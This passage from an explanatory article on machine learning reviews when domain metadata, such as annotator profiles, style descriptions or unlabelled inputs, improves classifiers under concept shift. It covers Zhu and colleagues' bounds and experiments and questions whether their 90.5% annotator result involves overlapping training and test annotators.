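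The gain depends on how often the metadata changes the best answer and on how much better the new answer is. Zhu and colleagues measure the second quantity with the margin γ(x, m), the probability of the most likely label minus the probability of the runner-up. In the example, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every sentence and group. Their general result is

E[γ(X, M) · 1{f_pool ≠ f_DI}] ≤ R_pool − R_DI ≤ P(f_pool ≠ f_DI)

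Here f_pool is the best classifier without the metadata, and f_DI is the best classifier with it. The lower limit counts each disagreement between them in proportion to its margin, and the upper limit counts each one in full. In the example, they disagree for one of the two groups on 40% of sentences, so they disagree 20% of the time overall. The limits are therefore 16% and 20%, and the true gain is 16%. With two labels the lower limit is always exact, because choosing the wrong label lowers the chance of being correct by exactly the margin.

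Metadata therefore brings no gain when concept shift leaves the best answer unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a simpler guarantee from two numbers:

- γ is a lower limit on the margin that holds for every input and every value of the metadata.
- ε is a lower limit on the probability that two values of the metadata, drawn independently for the same input, lead to different best answers.

Whenever both are above zero,

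R_pool − R_DI ≥ γε / 2

In the example, two random annotators belong to different groups half the time, and the groups disagree on 40% of sentences, so ε is 0.2. The guaranteed gain is 0.8 × 0.2 / 2 = 8 percentage points, which is half the true gain.

The proof explains the factor of 2. For a given sentence, let π be the share of annotators whose metadata makes the pooled answer the best one. The pooled answer is then the wrong choice for a share 1 − π. Two random annotators have different best answers with probability at most

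1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π)

So the pooled classifier makes the wrong choice at least half as often as two random annotators need different answers, and each wrong choice carries a penalty of at least γ. This lower bound is loose when annotators are evenly split and nearly exact when a small minority dissents. If π is 99%, two random annotators differ 1.98% of the time, and half of that is 0.99%, close to the true rate of 1%.

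The guarantee is fragile because γ has to hold for every input, so a single sentence that leaves the domain-informed classifier undecided between two labels makes γ zero. The inequality with the average margin does not have this weakness. Both results concern the best possible classifiers, which a network trained on limited data may not come close to.

Zhu and colleagues give a matching inequality, with upper and lower limits, for the remaining gap, R_DI − R_full, which measures what the metadata leaves out. Blanchard and colleagues had already shown that this gap is never negative and had given a condition under which it is zero. In the example, each annotator is fully predictable, so the margin is 1. The group's answer is wrong for 10% of annotators, and both limits equal 10%.

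### When one classifier does suit every domain

In the opposite case, a single function of x, called a universal Bayes classifier, is the Bayes classifier in every domain. R_pool, R_DI and R_full are then equal, so domain information cannot lower the Bayes risk. This happens, for instance, when the domains have no inputs in common. If no image could be both a photograph and a pencil sketch, one function can apply one rule to photographs and another to sketches.

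Domain information can still help a model that is too simple to express that function. Zhu and colleagues give an example with inputs between 0 and 2 in one domain, where the label changes at 1, and between 4 and 6 in the other, where it changes at 5. A classifier with a single threshold can classify every input correctly in only one domain. If 60% of inputs come from the first domain, the classifier's lowest possible error is 20%. If the threshold can depend on the domain, the error can be zero. The advantage disappears as the models become more flexible.

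They tested this on PACS by freezing a pretrained network and training a linear classifier on its features. The domain-informed version also received features of a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". These are the average accuracies on the unseen style:

| Pretrained network | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% |
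| DINOv2, small | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% |

In each family the large network gains less than the small one, as the theory predicts. The gain does not fall steadily with size, though, because a medium-sized DINOv3 network gains the most (from 91.3% to 94.0%). With the large CLIP network, pooled ERM already classifies 98.6% of the images correctly, so the style description could add at most 1.4 points. This supports the assumption of a universal Bayes classifier fairly directly.

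Zhu and colleagues argue that pooled ERM is so hard to beat on image benchmarks because these benchmarks have a universal Bayes classifier. This explains why information about the test domain adds little there, but not why alignment adds little. CS-CMNIST also has a universal Bayes classifier, yet the joint methods of Nguyen and colleagues did far better than pooled ERM on its ten-class version. Pooled ERM may not find a universal Bayes classifier from the seen domains, even when one exists.

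### A jump of 41 points

Zhu and colleagues report their largest gain on data whose annotators disagree. In the data set, by Díaz and colleagues (2018), people rated the sentiment of short texts on a five-point scale. The training texts are tweets and the test texts come from blog posts about age. Each text has four or five annotators, and about 40% of the labels conflict.

Zhu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the text together with a profile of the annotator. The profile has twelve items: age, race, Hispanic or Latino origin, where the person grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. These are the accuracies on the test set:

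| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IRM | 48.1% |
| CORAL | 48.4% |
| GroupDRO | 49.1% |
| Pooled ERM | 49.1% |
| D3G | 54.2% |
| Domain-informed ERM | 90.5% |

Methods that predict from the text alone all score about the same, as expected if R_pool limits them. D3G also uses the profiles. It trains a separate final layer for each training domain and weights the layers' predictions according to the metadata. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this design performs worse when there are many domains with few labels each, and here there are 1,481 annotators with about 40 training labels each.

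But the 90.5% is probably not a result on unseen domains. Zhu and colleagues count 1,481 annotators in the training set and 878 in the test set. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) count 1,481 annotators and 60,654 labels in the entire data set. That number of labels is exactly the sum of Zhu and colleagues' training set (59,235) and test set (1,419). If these counts are right, every annotator in the test set also appears in the training set. Zhu and colleagues describe the test reviewers in their Amazon experiment as unseen, but do not say this of the annotators.

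Earlier work on the same data suggests the same thing. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used training and test sets of about the same sizes and state that both contain the same annotators. According to the data card for their collection on Hugging Face, a website that hosts data sets, when a data set came with its own test set, they removed any test labels from people who were absent from the training set. Deng also co-wrote the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

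The overlap matters because a detailed profile can identify a person. Twelve items with only two values each would give 4,096 possible profiles for 1,481 people. Real answers are not spread evenly across profiles, but most of the items have more than two values. A network could therefore learn how particular people label without learning how age or politics affects anyone else's labels.

Orlikowski and colleagues found this pattern with only four items: age, gender, race and education. They trained Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, to predict individual annotators' labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For annotators who also appeared in training, the four items improved predictions on all five tasks. An arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved predictions much more, and adding the four items to it brought no substantial further improvement. The four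 items helped mainly with annotators whose combination of answers was unique.

The four items had negligible benefit on all five tasks when tested with new annotators, which is the test that corresponds to domain generalisation. One of those tasks used the same sentiment data. The twelve-item profiles might carry over better to new annotators, since they include politics and region, but Zhu and colleagues do not report testing this.

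But overlap alone does not explain a score as high as 90.5%. Deng and colleagues also knew who wrote each label. They gave BERT one learned vector for each annotator and another that summarised that annotator's other labels, and reached 64.6%. Their best result with any network was 69.8%.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues narrows down where the gain comes from. They froze two language models and trained small classifiers on the features of the text and the profile:

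| Classifier and frozen model | Text only | Text and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DistilBERT | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Linear, multilingual BERT | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Small neural network, DistilBERT | 55.1% | 78.5% |
| Small neural network, multilingual BERT | 53.9% | 83.4% |

A linear classifier can use a person's profile only to shift the scores of all texts by the same amounts, for example because that person tends to give positive ratings. This shift improved results by less than one point, so most of the gain depends on the combination of person and text. The networks may have learned how individuals react to particular topics, or some regularity in how the data were collected may reveal the answers. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

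### Using unlabelled inputs as the metadata

A new domain often comes without a profile or description, but its unlabelled inputs may be available. Zhu and colleagues treat this as the special case in which M is the domain's input distribution, P(X). Blanchard and colleagues originally worked in this setting, which they later called "marginal transfer learning".

The predictor takes two inputs, a whole distribution and a single example. As *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) sets it out, the learner attaches to every labelled example a sample of the inputs from the same domain. A kernel then measures how similar two such pairs are:

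k((P, x), (P′, x′)) = k₁(P, P′) × k₂(x, x′)

Because the kernel multiplies the two similarities, a training example strongly influences a prediction only if it resembles the new input and comes from a similar domain. Suppose two past patients each had a blood cell with a similarity of 0.9 to a new patient's cell. If the first patient's cells as a whole have a similarity of 0.9 to the new patient's, and the second patient's have a similarity of only 0.1, the two training cells get weights of 0.81 and 0.09.

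Blanchard and colleagues prove that as the numbers of domains, labelled examples and unlabelled test inputs grow, the error approaches the best possible value, R_DI with P(X) as the metadata. This value can be as high as R_pool. The method relies on their hypothesis that a domain's input distribution P(X) carries information about its P(Y|X). The hypothesis fails completely when the domains are annotators who all read the same sentences, because their input distributions are identical and no amount of unlabelled text can show how one of them will label.

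Coloured MNIST fully satisfies the hypothesis, although it is a standard test for methods that discard features whose relation to the label changes between domains. The more often colour matches the label, the more often it also agrees with shape. Someone who knew the exact relation between these two rates could therefore work out from unlabelled images how reliable colour is, and would find that predictions based on colour have to be reversed in the unseen domain.

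A model could not learn to do this from the usual two seen domains, because the prediction from colour never needs reversing in either of them. It would need seen domains in which the reliability of colour varies more widely. Marginal transfer learning therefore needs P(X) to indicate which classifier suits a domain, and it needs enough varied domains to learn that connection.

The Amazon experiment by Zhu and colleagues tests the idea on real data. The task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their stars, hoping that writing style would give some indication of how generously the person rates.

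| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 72.2% | 55.1% |
| D3G | 71.8% | 54.7% |
| Domain-informed ERM | 73.4% | 56.4% |

The gain of 1.2 points is small, and pooled ERM's average varied by about 1.1 points between three runs. But the extra reviews also helped in four further comparisons with frozen language models, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the benefit is probably real. Unlike the result for annotators, it applies to people the model had not seen. Writing style seems to reveal only a little about how a reviewer rates.

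Results elsewhere are mixed too. Zhu and colleagues cite a large comparison by Sagawa and colleagues (2022) on ten data sets, in which methods with access to unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ERM baselines. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier work had not established when marginal transfer learning works, how to detect its failures or how to choose between models with and without the extra input. It also compares the approach to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, although those examples are labelled and the ones in marginal transfer learning are not.

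### How common is this problem?

Tabular data provided early evidence that concept shift is common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. Such changes can arise because a table with a few dozen columns omits many causes of an outcome. If two regions differ in wages, for instance, people with the same job, education and working hours may fall on different sides of an income threshold.

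Five data sets are too few to estimate how often this happens in general. P(Y|X) can also change without changing the best prediction, so the domains in such a study may still share a Bayes classifier. The same applies to the enzyme families between which Chen and Xia measured mostly concept-driven shifts. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the tabular study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, for the finding that no domain adaptation method consistently beats ordinary ERM under concept shift. They contrast this with the gains possible with metadata.

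Disagreement between annotators of language data is easy to count but hard to interpret. Some of it consists of mistakes, and Deng and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to tell a mistake from a genuine difference of opinion. Knowing who the annotator is provides a partial test, because it can help predict systematic differences between people but not purely random mistakes.

Deng and colleagues made this comparison on five data sets with more than 50 annotators each. The table shows the accuracy of BERT with the text alone and with the best of their three ways of representing the annotator:

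| Task | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with representation | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Which text is funnier | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| What a text implies | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

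For known annotators, the gains range from 1.6 points for hate speech to 17.5 for sentiment. Annotators therefore seem to differ systematically on all five tasks, though to very different degrees. The gains probably understate these differences, because most annotators supplied too few labels for a network to fully learn their habits. When a question has a clear answer, annotators can agree almost completely. In another of Deng and colleagues' data sets, annotators judged whether an indirect reply in the television series *Friends* means yes or no, and only four of about 5,600 examples have more than one label.

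None of the representations helped with new annotators, which is unsurprising because they encode individuals and a new individual has no training labels. The failure of the demographic items in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments is more informative, because those items were available for new annotators too. Conflicts between domains are common in subjective language tasks, but researchers have yet to find metadata that reliably predicts how a new annotator will label text.
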